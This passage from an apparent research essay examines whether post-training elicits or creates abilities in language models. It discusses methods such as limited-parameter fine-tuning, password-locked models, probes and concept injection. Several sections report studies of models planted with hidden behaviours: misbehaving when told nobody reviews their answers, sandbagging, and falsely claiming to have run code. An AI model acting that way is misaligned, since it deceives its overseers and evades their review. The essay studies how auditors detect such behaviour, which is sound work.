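The failures of the smaller models are harder to interpret. They may have lacked the necessary parts, in which case distillation on more data would have to add them. But larger models may also learn more from any set of examples, including examples of something new. The paper addresses one version of this explanation by training the large model with a rank-1 LoRA, which has about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The model still improved a lot, so its advantage doesn't depend on having more parameters to adjust. It could still have a general advantage in learning from few examples. To test for one, a researcher could teach all three models an invented procedure from 29 examples and see whether the largest learns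 it best.

The smaller models' loss on new solutions improved, although their reasoning hardly did. They had presumably learned to predict the style of DeepSeek-R1's writing. Excess description length calculated over whole solutions would have included this stylistic learning, so a researcher should also check whether the behaviour has appeared.

### Training only part of the model

Limited-parameter fine-tuning compares how easily different models learn the same behaviour, or how easily one model learns different behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed it to find behaviours that chat models show only in unusual circumstances. They fine-tune a model for a short time, usually 100 steps, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction *p* of the trainable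 parameters. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. They repeat this at several fractions and calculate:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all the trainable parameters

A value near 1 means the limited training worked about as well as the full training. The value means little without a comparison, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues therefore use control models, which they believe lack the hidden behaviour, and control behaviours, which they believe the model doesn't have.

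| Model and hidden behaviour | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to misbehave in one way when told that nobody reviews its answers | Five matching versions trained to behave well | At 5%, each misbehaved more than its control |
| Seven versions of Qwen3-14B from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours | The original Qwen3-14B | Clearest separation at 10–20% |
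| Gemma 3 27B, which expresses distress in long conversations | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | At 15–25%, only Gemma showed as much distress as after full training |
| Gemma 3 27B, the same behaviour | Answering in Greek, and mentioning birds in almost every sentence | Distress appeared fully at 5%, while the controls needed at least 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run | Lashing out at the user, and recommending hard drugs | At 5%, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both controls |

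For the larger models, these are fractions of a LoRA adapter, so 5% is far less than 5% of the model's own parameters.

The first row of the table shows that the method can find what prompting misses. Kane and colleagues tried ten attacks, such as planting text at the start of the model's answer, on those five models and their controls, and none distinguished the two groups. In the AuditBench result, the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours, so an auditor may not need to guess the behaviour exactly.

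The method works only when the fraction of parameters trained is within a certain range. If too few are trained, no model learns anything, and if all of them are, every model learns the behaviour. The range varies between models and experiments. One model, trained to leave tasks unfinished, didn't recover its behaviour at 5%, and differed most from its control between 10% and 50%. Gemma needed at least 15% to express full distress in one experiment and 5% in another. Someone who picked the fraction after seeing the results could easily find a difference that was due to chance. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there.

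### Applying the method to a base model

All of these experiments used chat models, and they measured what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Gemma can presumably write Greek, yet it took at least a quarter of the adapter's parameters to make it answer English questions in Greek. A researcher who took this as evidence about ability would have concluded that Gemma learned Greek during fine-tuning. Likewise, Qwen can probably write an angry reply, but it was slow to learn to give them, possibly because its developers' safety training discourages them.

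A researcher could adapt the method to test whether a base model already has the arithmetic checker, although Kane and colleagues didn't try anything like this. The main difficulty is finding controls, which would have to be similar base models known to lack the checker. One could be pretrained on the same text with every correction removed, but that would be very expensive for a model of useful size.

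Comparing against a control behaviour takes much less compute. A suitable control is the arbitrary rule from the discussion of prompting, where the teacher marks every sum with an even total. The researcher would train the base model to correct wrong sums and, separately, to mark even ones, using the same layout and number of examples. If correcting sums needed only 5% of the parameters and marking even ones needed 25%, the base model was probably closer to correcting errors than to following a new rule of similar length. If both needed 5%, the experiment would show only that rules of this kind are easy to learn.

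### Why a low cost doesn't prove that the mechanism was there

Even for single facts, the amount of training a model needs varies with how often it already answers correctly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 medical terms and their code numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one was right. The model learned those terms after 2.9 passes through the data on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Among the terms with latent knowledge, it needed 1.0 passes if at least a tenth of the samples had been right and 3.4 if fewer had.

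More prior knowledge makes learning faster, but no number of passes cleanly separated the terms for which the model had shown latent knowledge from those for which it hadn't. After 20 passes, it had also learned 69.7% of the terms in the second group. Some of these may have been misclassified, since an answer that the model gives once in a hundred attempts has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 samples. Someone who knew only that the model had learned a given term after five passes couldn't have said with confidence whether it had shown latent knowledge of that term before training.

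Simple new behaviours can also take very little information to teach. Donoway and colleagues consider a learner choosing among several possible rules. If there are eight, and each predicts a different answer to the same question, then a single example identifies the right one and supplies 3 bits. They use this to explain how one example can bring out an existing ability, but the same calculation applies to a new one. Suppose a base model has an error signal and can write eight different phrases, but nothing connects the signal to any of them. Specifying which phrase to connect takes 3 bits. It would take about the same number of bits if all eight connections existed and the model only had to learn which to use.

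If the model needs little training to acquire the behaviour, that is fairly good evidence that the base model already had the complicated parts, such as whatever computes the correct sum, but poor evidence about whether it had a simple link between them. This is a serious limitation because, in cases such as backtracking, researchers suspect that the base model has the parts but lacks a connection between them.

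A need for extensive training is also ambiguous, because an ability can be present but suppressed. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities behind a password, and in one case only fine-tuning brought the ability out. Pretraining can unintentionally have a similar effect on a base model by teaching it to leave wrong sums uncorrected. Fine-tuning then has to overcome this tendency, so the amount of training needed depends partly on how strong the tendency is.

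In a better design, the training examples cannot teach what the test measures. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to examine methods meant to remove facts from a model. After applying these methods, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others that nobody could guess from them. This recovered 88% of the accuracy from before the removal. For the checker, a researcher could train the base model to correct wrong sums and then see whether it also corrects a sentence that places Paris in Italy. If it does, it must already have known where Paris is, because the sums contain nothing about geography. But training on the sums could have taught it to connect errors of every kind to corrections, so the test doesn't show whether that connection existed before training.

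### What a base model can reach

If no particular amount of training separates eliciting an ability from creating one, researchers have to choose where to draw the line. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base it on what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and optimisation, and without moving too far from the original model. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds a behaviour to the set.

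Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Many kinds of reinforcement learning reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The best possible result of such training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ base model's probability × exp(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose the base model corrects a wrong sum once in 1,000 attempts, a correction earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a correction by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 96%. On a benchmark, this would look like a new skill, although training had only reweighted something the base model already did. If the base model had corrected sums once in a billion attempts, the same training would raise the probability to only 0.002%. In practice, it would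 probably have no effect, because the model would never produce a correction to reward.

An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. If any probability above zero were enough for an answer to count as present, nearly every answer would already be present, so Li and Liu define what is accessible by a practical budget.

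Li and Liu describe four situations. In the first, the base model readily produces the behaviour. In the second, it does so so rarely that finding an example takes many samples. In the third, ordinary sampling cannot reach the behaviour because success depends on a long series of unlikely steps. In the fourth, the model cannot produce the behaviour without new information. Li and Liu count the first two as elicitation. The third can involve creation if training changes how the model finds solutions, for instance by saving promising partial answers or rewarding correct steps.

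Whether a base model seems able to find a solution depends on the sampling method and budget. In the earlier example of a 30-step solution, where the model has a 70% chance of getting each step right, ordinary sampling would find the solution about once in 44,000 attempts. If a checker approved each step before the model went on, the model would need only about 43 attempts at individual steps. A researcher limited to 1,000 ordinary samples would therefore conclude that the solution was out of reach, even though the base model could find it with the checker or a million samples.

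Li and Liu accept that accessibility depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the budget, and that there is no single correct way to estimate it. The definition is still useful because it makes a vague claim testable, for example that a base model doesn't correct sums within 1,000 samples on a given set of prompts. It also explains why knowing that a developer used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether the training created anything.

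If a test allows enough fine-tuning, the base model can learn almost any behaviour, so none would count as new. Preference training a base model on injected concepts would raise the same problem, because the training might create the ability it was meant to reveal. A researcher therefore has to fix the amount of training in advance, ideally at a level too low to teach comparable behaviours that the base model is known to lack.

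Even then, the result concerns behaviour rather than mechanism. Li and Liu define accessibility by a model's outputs, and Donoway and colleagues point out that excess description length doesn't reveal how a model improved its predictions. A base model that learned to correct sums from 3 bits might use the fine-tuned model's error signal, or it might write each sum out again and compare the totals. To find out, a researcher would have to look for the error signal inside the newly trained model and check whether the corrections depend on it.

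## How do the tests perform when the answer is known in advance?

Researchers calibrate a test by running it on models where they already know the answer, which lets them estimate its sensitivity and false positive rate. Some tests miss abilities that are known to be present, and others give positive results for mechanisms in networks that have learned nothing.

Calibrating a test well takes many models. If a test finds the mechanism in 20 out of 20 models known to have it, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 86%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, it would have to succeed in 59 out of 59. The models also have to resemble the base model, which is harder to arrange.

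### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers can hide an ability in a model and then see which methods find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model. The password brought the good answers back, so the ability was clearly still there. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

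On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Poor examples limited the recovery, no matter how many were used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so rarely right that training had little to reward. The same test can therefore detect one ability and miss another in a model of similar size.

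*The Elicitation Game* compared more methods and included models that were harder to unlock because their training had disrupted the activations behind the hidden ability. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model solved examples or the start of an answer was moderately effective. This recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, where steering vectors failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning unlocked the harder models.

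If steering can't bring out an ability that a password brings out immediately, failing to steer a base model is very weak evidence that it lacks a mechanism. Other steering vectors might do better, since Gröger and colleagues found trained vectors worked far more often than computed ones.

Fine-tuning can also produce false positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single correct example. This restored the hidden abilities, but it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging.

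### Hidden abilities and unused ones

An ability that pretraining left unused may be harder to find than one that researchers hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models specifically to do the tasks well, which probably made the hidden abilities more prominent than they would naturally be. The lock was also a single simple condition, while whether a base model uses an ability may depend on the context in complicated ways.

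They also checked whether a lock added by fine-tuning is unusually shallow. They trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions one after another. Some had the lock from the start of training, and others learned the functions first and were then locked by fine-tuning. Unlocking the models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as much data. This was still a small amount, but the difference suggests that tests on fine-tuned locks somewhat overestimate sensitivity.

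A more important difference for claims about missing connections is that a password-locked model has the whole mechanism, from reading the problem to writing the answer, and the password only switches it on. A base model with an error signal that isn't connected to a correction has no complete mechanism to switch on. A test that finds 95% of locked abilities might find far fewer unconnected signals, so we can't assume the same rate for both.

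Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, show that a behavioural test can be a very poor test for representations. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several equivalent ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these, for example three out of six. The models soon almost stopped writing the missing forms, but they continued to treat a missing form in the input as equivalent to the others for orders of magnitude more training steps.

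During that period, someone who only sampled the models' outputs would have concluded that the models had lost the missing forms. A model pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay. In both cases the behaviour was absent because fine-tuning suppressed it, whereas in a base model it is absent because of pretraining. Sampling would miss the representation in either case.

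### What the same tests find in untrained networks

The easiest way to measure false positives is to run the test on untrained networks. If a test finds a mechanism in an untrained network as easily as in a base model, a positive result in the base model is no evidence that pretraining created the mechanism.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the inner layers of small transformers random and trained only the embeddings, which convert tokens into activations at the start and activations into predictions at the end. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of narrow models they trained fully. Width is the number of activations per token.

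| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Deciding whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

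The wide random networks had attention patterns like those researchers have described in trained models, but they were much worse than trained networks at memorising arbitrary facts. In a separate test at width 128, a network with random layers memorised 4.5% of a list of random pairs, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers could already do these tasks and only needed the right encoding. If so, an untrained network doesn't lack the mechanism. One could also say that training the embeddings supplied the missing part. Either way, a base model that learns a task when a researcher retrains only its embeddings doesn't show that pretraining contributed the mechanism. Better evidence would be that the base model needs less data to learn the task than a random network of the same width.

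Switching off parts of a network isn't necessarily safer, even though it adds nothing to the weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) built a good image classifier this way. They gave every weight in a large random network a score, adjusted only the scores, and kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores. The resulting network correctly classified 73.3% of the photographs in a standard test, as many as a smaller network with trained weights.

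The choice of which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can hold about 61 million bits of information. The result also depended on how the random weights were drawn. The 73.3% came from weights that were all the same size within a layer and differed only in sign, while weights drawn from a bell curve gave 68.0%.

Masking works in transformers too. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used the same random weights in every layer, with a different mask for each layer. On one translation test, the masked model scored 29.45 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was about 85% of a trained model's score.

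Given these results, the neurons that Yu and colleagues selected for refusing are weak evidence by themselves. *Break It Down* (2023) uses masks to find subnetworks that handle one part of a task. It also describes a suitable control, which is to repeat the search on untrained models. If the search succeeds there too, the subnetwork's behaviour is little evidence of what the trained model had learned.

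Even a prompt can supply a computation. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that the right prompt makes a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a kernel estimator, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging the most similar examples. The proof relies on specially constructed prompts, so it doesn't show that ordinary instructions can do this.

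### When a flexible test creates what it finds

A search that can adjust more is more likely to build the mechanism itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues, for example, used nonlinear maps to match untrained models to an algorithm. Their two smallest models never learned the name-completion task, yet they matched the algorithm better before training than after full training.

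Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore avoided the false positives here, but it would miss any mechanism that the model encodes nonlinearly. The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments because it applies only to networks that solve the task. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the experiments, though, the learned maps also worked on held-out examples, so testing on held-out examples isn't enough to prevent false positives.

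Probes have a similar problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

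| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. The large nonlinear probe learned the random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

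For the arithmetic checker, a researcher could train one probe on the true labels and a second on labels of "right" or "wrong" assigned to each sum at random. If both were tested on the same sums they were trained on, and the second did nearly as well as the first, the first might only have memorised which sums were wrong.

Other researchers have questioned whether random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on random labels. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments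 suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the model's representations may also contribute.

A control is more convincing when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations, when copied from a model's written reasoning, will help it answer directly. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the scale used, chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

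Claims of presence need such controls as much as claims of absence do. Suppose that a very flexible test gives a positive result for 99% of the models that have a mechanism and 90% of those that don't. A positive result then raises the probability that the mechanism is present from 0.5 to only 0.52.

### Leaving a rule out of pretraining

An untrained network is a weak control because it has learned nothing. A test could correctly find no mechanism there and still give a false positive in a base model that has learned a great deal about language but lacks the mechanism in question. A stricter control is a model pretrained on similar text with one thing left out.

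*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, using small models that write children's stories. Some models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to stop, using three methods and two learning rates. A control model never saw a story with a twist in pretraining. They then trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to count them.

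| Training steps | Stories with a twist, six suppressed models | Stories with a twist, control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–69% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–88% | 31% |
| 300 | 50–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–94% | 81% |

After 30 steps of retraining, every model that had once been able to write twists scored higher than the control. After 3,000 steps, the difference had disappeared. This is direct evidence that researchers can use measured retraining to distinguish an old ability from a new one, if they stop early enough. The control scored 12% before it had trained on any twists, so either the classifier made mistakes or the model wrote some twists by accident. Two of the suppressed models also scored 12% before retraining, so a researcher couldn't have distinguished them from the control by their behaviour alone.

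The evidence is thin, though. There was only one control model, and almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. If each came from 16 stories, the narrowest gap at 30 steps would be seven stories against five.

Jain and colleagues also studied models that had mostly learned to count the letter *a* in pretraining, where only 0.1% of the examples were about counting *b*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b* on strings where *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings with this pattern, which suggests that they counted *a* and added one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability to count *a*. Anyone who had tested the models only on strings like those in the fine-tuning data would have thought the models had learned to count *b*.

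In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the later stages of training as well. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each of which chains together arithmetic operations in a setting such as a zoo or a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

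In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning did not increase the share of such problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. But when the researchers applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, that share rose for those problems and for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed to solve. The result depended on how well pretraining had covered the problems, so it supports both sides of the dispute about reinforcement learning.

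It also shows what repeated sampling can detect. The pretrained model had learned every operation that the longest problems required, yet 128 attempts at each problem produced almost no solutions. Repeated sampling, although a fair test of whether the model could solve the problems, was therefore a very poor test of whether it had the necessary operations.

In another experiment, pretraining covered long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second. Zhang and colleagues varied the second setting's share of the pretraining data, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of all lengths in both settings. The ability to solve long problems carried over to the second setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when its share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or zero.

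They conclude that reinforcement learning needs something from pretraining to build on. This limit applies to reinforcement learning in particular because it has to start from the model's own attempts. Supervised examples might have taught the model the second setting directly.

### Combining old skills and forming new ones

The models in these experiments had already practised chaining operations, so reinforcement learning extended a skill they had. It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine two skills it has only learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions such as *f* and *g* but never saw *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and this skill carried over to new settings.

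*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of arithmetic and acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its models could solve the individual problems, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement unless supervised training had included chains of two. The results may differ because *f*(*g*(*x*)) combines only two functions, while these models had to start with chains of at least three. They would have solved those by chance less often, so the reward would have had fewer correct answers to reinforce. Starting reinforcement learning with chains of two, without any supervised examples of them, would test this explanation.

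Models that learn to combine skills don't learn every combination equally well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and with unfamiliar arrangements of the operations. But they learned balanced arrangements before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 20 − (2 × (3 + 4)).

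Results on harder mathematics are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems combining those skills. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

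These results are reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills in new ways, at least when the model sometimes succeeds by chance. They are much weaker evidence that it can create a basic skill that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Most of the results concern behaviour, so they don't show whether a new combination has its own circuit or reuses a general method for using the result of one step in the next.

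### What an arbitrary trigger guarantees

Pretraining a large model with one rule left out is expensive. It is much cheaper to invent a rule that the base model can't have learned. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a base model to correct wrong sums only when the text contains the phrase "violet harpsichord 7". If the researcher picked the phrase at random after pretraining, the base model can't have learned that it calls for corrections.

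That guarantees only that the link between the phrase and the corrections is new. The base model may already detect wrong sums, write corrections and recognise a phrase from earlier in the text. It may even have a general mechanism for doing one thing when another appears, since language models can follow such rules in a prompt. Fine-tuning might then only have to link this phrase to the corrections. The passwords in the locked models are triggers of this kind, and those models could code long before the passwords were added.

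Triggers are still useful for calibrating tests of missing connections. For example, if activations copied from the fine-tuned model make the base model write a correction, it is certainly wrong to conclude that the base model had the link from the trigger.

Each new phrase gives another case where the link is known to be absent. A researcher could train 59 versions of one model, each with a different phrase, and count how often a test wrongly detects the link in the base model. If the test made no such errors, its false positive rate would probably be below about 5% for links of this kind in this model. The researcher would still have to keep one of the parts, such as the error signal, out of pretraining to be sure that it is new.

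### From small models to large ones

A small artificial model can show that a test sometimes fails, but not how often it fails in a large language model. Even a clear threshold in the small model may not apply to a large one. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 1% of the pretraining data was about 100 million tokens, which would be 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Even fairly obscure subjects on the web might pass the threshold if it depends on the number of tokens, but most would not if it depends on their share of the corpus. The experiment used only one corpus size, so it can't show which matters.

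Small models also have little to reuse. When a rule is missing from an artificial grammar, a model trained on that grammar may know nothing similar, whereas a model pretrained on the web probably has something related to almost any rule. Jain and colleagues think a large pretrained model is unlikely to lack every ability relevant to a new task. Controlled experiments may therefore exaggerate how often fine-tuning fails because the model lacks relevant abilities, and they make absence look more clear-cut than it usually is.

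False positives may become more common as models get larger. The random transformers that solved all four tasks at width 1,024 mostly failed at width 16, and large language models are several times wider than 1,024. A test might therefore give false positives in a large untrained network even if it gives none in a small one. Researchers should repeat the untrained-network control at the size of the base model they are studying, which takes fairly little compute because the control needs no pretraining.

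## Is the circuit for detecting injected concepts absent from base models?

Part of the circuit may be absent, but the published tests don't show that all of it is. Some post-trained models sometimes report noticing an injected thought when researchers inject a concept into the models' activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this ability to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B and called the circuit absent from the base model. The paper's experiments support the narrower claim that the base model doesn't report injections and that one component of the circuit responds weakly or not at all in that model.

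### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the experiment, called concept injection. To compute a vector for bread, for example, the researcher has the model read "Tell me about bread", takes the activation just before the answer, and subtracts the average activation for other words. The model then reads a short dialogue in which a researcher says they can inject "thoughts" into its activations, will do so on half of the trials, and want to know whether the model detects one and what it is about. On injection trials, the researcher adds the vector while the model reads the question and writes its answer, and on control trials they add nothing.

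Detecting an injected concept is harder to explain than naming it. A model with a bread vector in its activations tends to write about bread anyway, but the vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". One mundane explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, where the shift towards "yes" was no greater for the question about injected thoughts than for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?"

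A detection rate therefore means little without the rate on control trials. Macar and colleagues subtract one from the other:

discrimination = share of injection trials with a "yes" − share of control trials with a "yes"

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, detecting and naming the concept on about 20% of injection trials at the most effective layer and strength. The production models gave no false reports in 100 control trials. The base models Lindsey tried generally had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero once these were subtracted.

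### What the base models answered

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. The post-trained model reported an injection on 38.2% of injection trials and on none of the controls. The base model answered yes on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at the three lower strengths, and on 42.3% of controls. The two models would have seemed equally good from the injection trials alone.

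The mixed answers aren't surprising, since a story about an experiment on an AI could plausibly go either way. But the base model might have the same internal evidence as the post-trained model and need less of it to say yes. Signal detection theory offers a way to check. Suppose the evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, an injection shifts the curve upwards, and the model says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If the post-trained model's actual false positive rate is 0.1%, then detecting 38.2% of injections requires a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations. A base model with the same evidence and a threshold low enough to give 42.3% false positives would report over 99% of injections.

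The calculation is rough because the post-trained model's detection rate varied widely between concepts, from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk. Still, a lower threshold can't explain why the base model's answers didn't depend on whether a concept was injected. Any evidence of an injection that the base model had did not affect its answer on this prompt.

The scoring method could hide a small effect. The language model that graded the answers counted incoherent ones as "no", and injections make some answers incoherent. If a tenth of the base model's answers on injection trials were incoherent, 39.5% of all its answers would be about 44% of the coherent ones, slightly above the control rate. The base model would still be far worse than the post-trained one.

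OLMo 3.1 32B has a public checkpoint from each stage of training, so researchers can test when the ability to detect injected concepts appears. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version both had high false positive rates and did not discriminate between trials with and without an injected concept. After preference training, false positives fell to almost zero and discrimination rose to 9.8 percentage points.

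### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find the circuit in the post-trained Gemma. Transcoders are dictionaries that represent a multi-layer perceptron's computation as a sum of a few latents. They found two groups of latents that matter for detection.

The first group, called evidence carriers, becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to only some concepts. One that responds to geological terms is active when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small set of them is essential. Resetting 441,000 of them to their activity on control trials reduced the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%.

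The second group, the gates, pushes the model towards "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researcher adds the vector or subtracts it. When Macar and colleagues reset the activity of up to 200 gates to its level on control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into control trials made the model report injections that hadn't happened, up to 25.1% of the time.

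During an injection, resetting all the carriers for the highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, roughly doubled that gate's activity. So the injected vector activates carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model no longer defaults to "no".

### How much of the circuit did the base model lack?

To test whether the base model has this circuit, Macar and colleagues injected concepts and replaced the output of each layer's perceptron, one layer at a time, with its average output when no concept was injected. Doing this at layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2% in the post-trained model, but doing it at any layer of the base model made no meaningful difference. Copying perceptron outputs from injection trials into control trials also had no meaningful effect in the base model.

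The ablation and swap results add little to the behavioural result as evidence of absence. The base model answers yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so there is hardly any difference for an ablation to remove or a swap to create. The results would have been the same if the base model had carriers and gates that did not influence its answer to this prompt.

The second comparison measured the gates directly, so it doesn't depend on the model's answer. In the base model, the upside-down V of the highest-ranked gate was "substantially weaker". The main text describes the pattern as absent in two other gates, but the appendix describes it as absent only in the one in layer 50 and "substantially weaker" in the other. This suggests that the base model has a faint version of two of the three gates. The graphs cover only ten concepts.

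Even calling the circuit "weaker" in the base model may understate what that model has. Macar and colleagues applied transcoders trained on the post-trained model to both versions. This lets them compare the same latents, but a gate whose direction rotated during post-training would look weak in the base model. They avoided a related problem by computing the concept vectors separately in each model. However, the published detection rates for the base Gemma come from layer 37, the best layer in the post-trained model, and a different layer might work better in the base model.

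The gates also respond strongly to ordinary text. The highest-ranked gate is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no", and the gate in layer 50 is most active before phrases such as "to no avail". A base model would be expected to learn features that predict the word "no", because it is trained to predict text. Post-training may have taught the model to activate these features when someone asks about its thoughts.

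If so, the connection from carriers to gates could already exist in the base model without effect. Carriers work by suppressing a gate, and they can't suppress one that isn't active. A researcher could test this by raising the gate's activity in the base model and checking whether an injection lowers it. Macar and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison of the evidence carriers in the base model. They favour the view that post-training developed the gating mechanism rather than merely bringing out an existing one, though they acknowledge they haven't identified how.

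### Three tests that are missing

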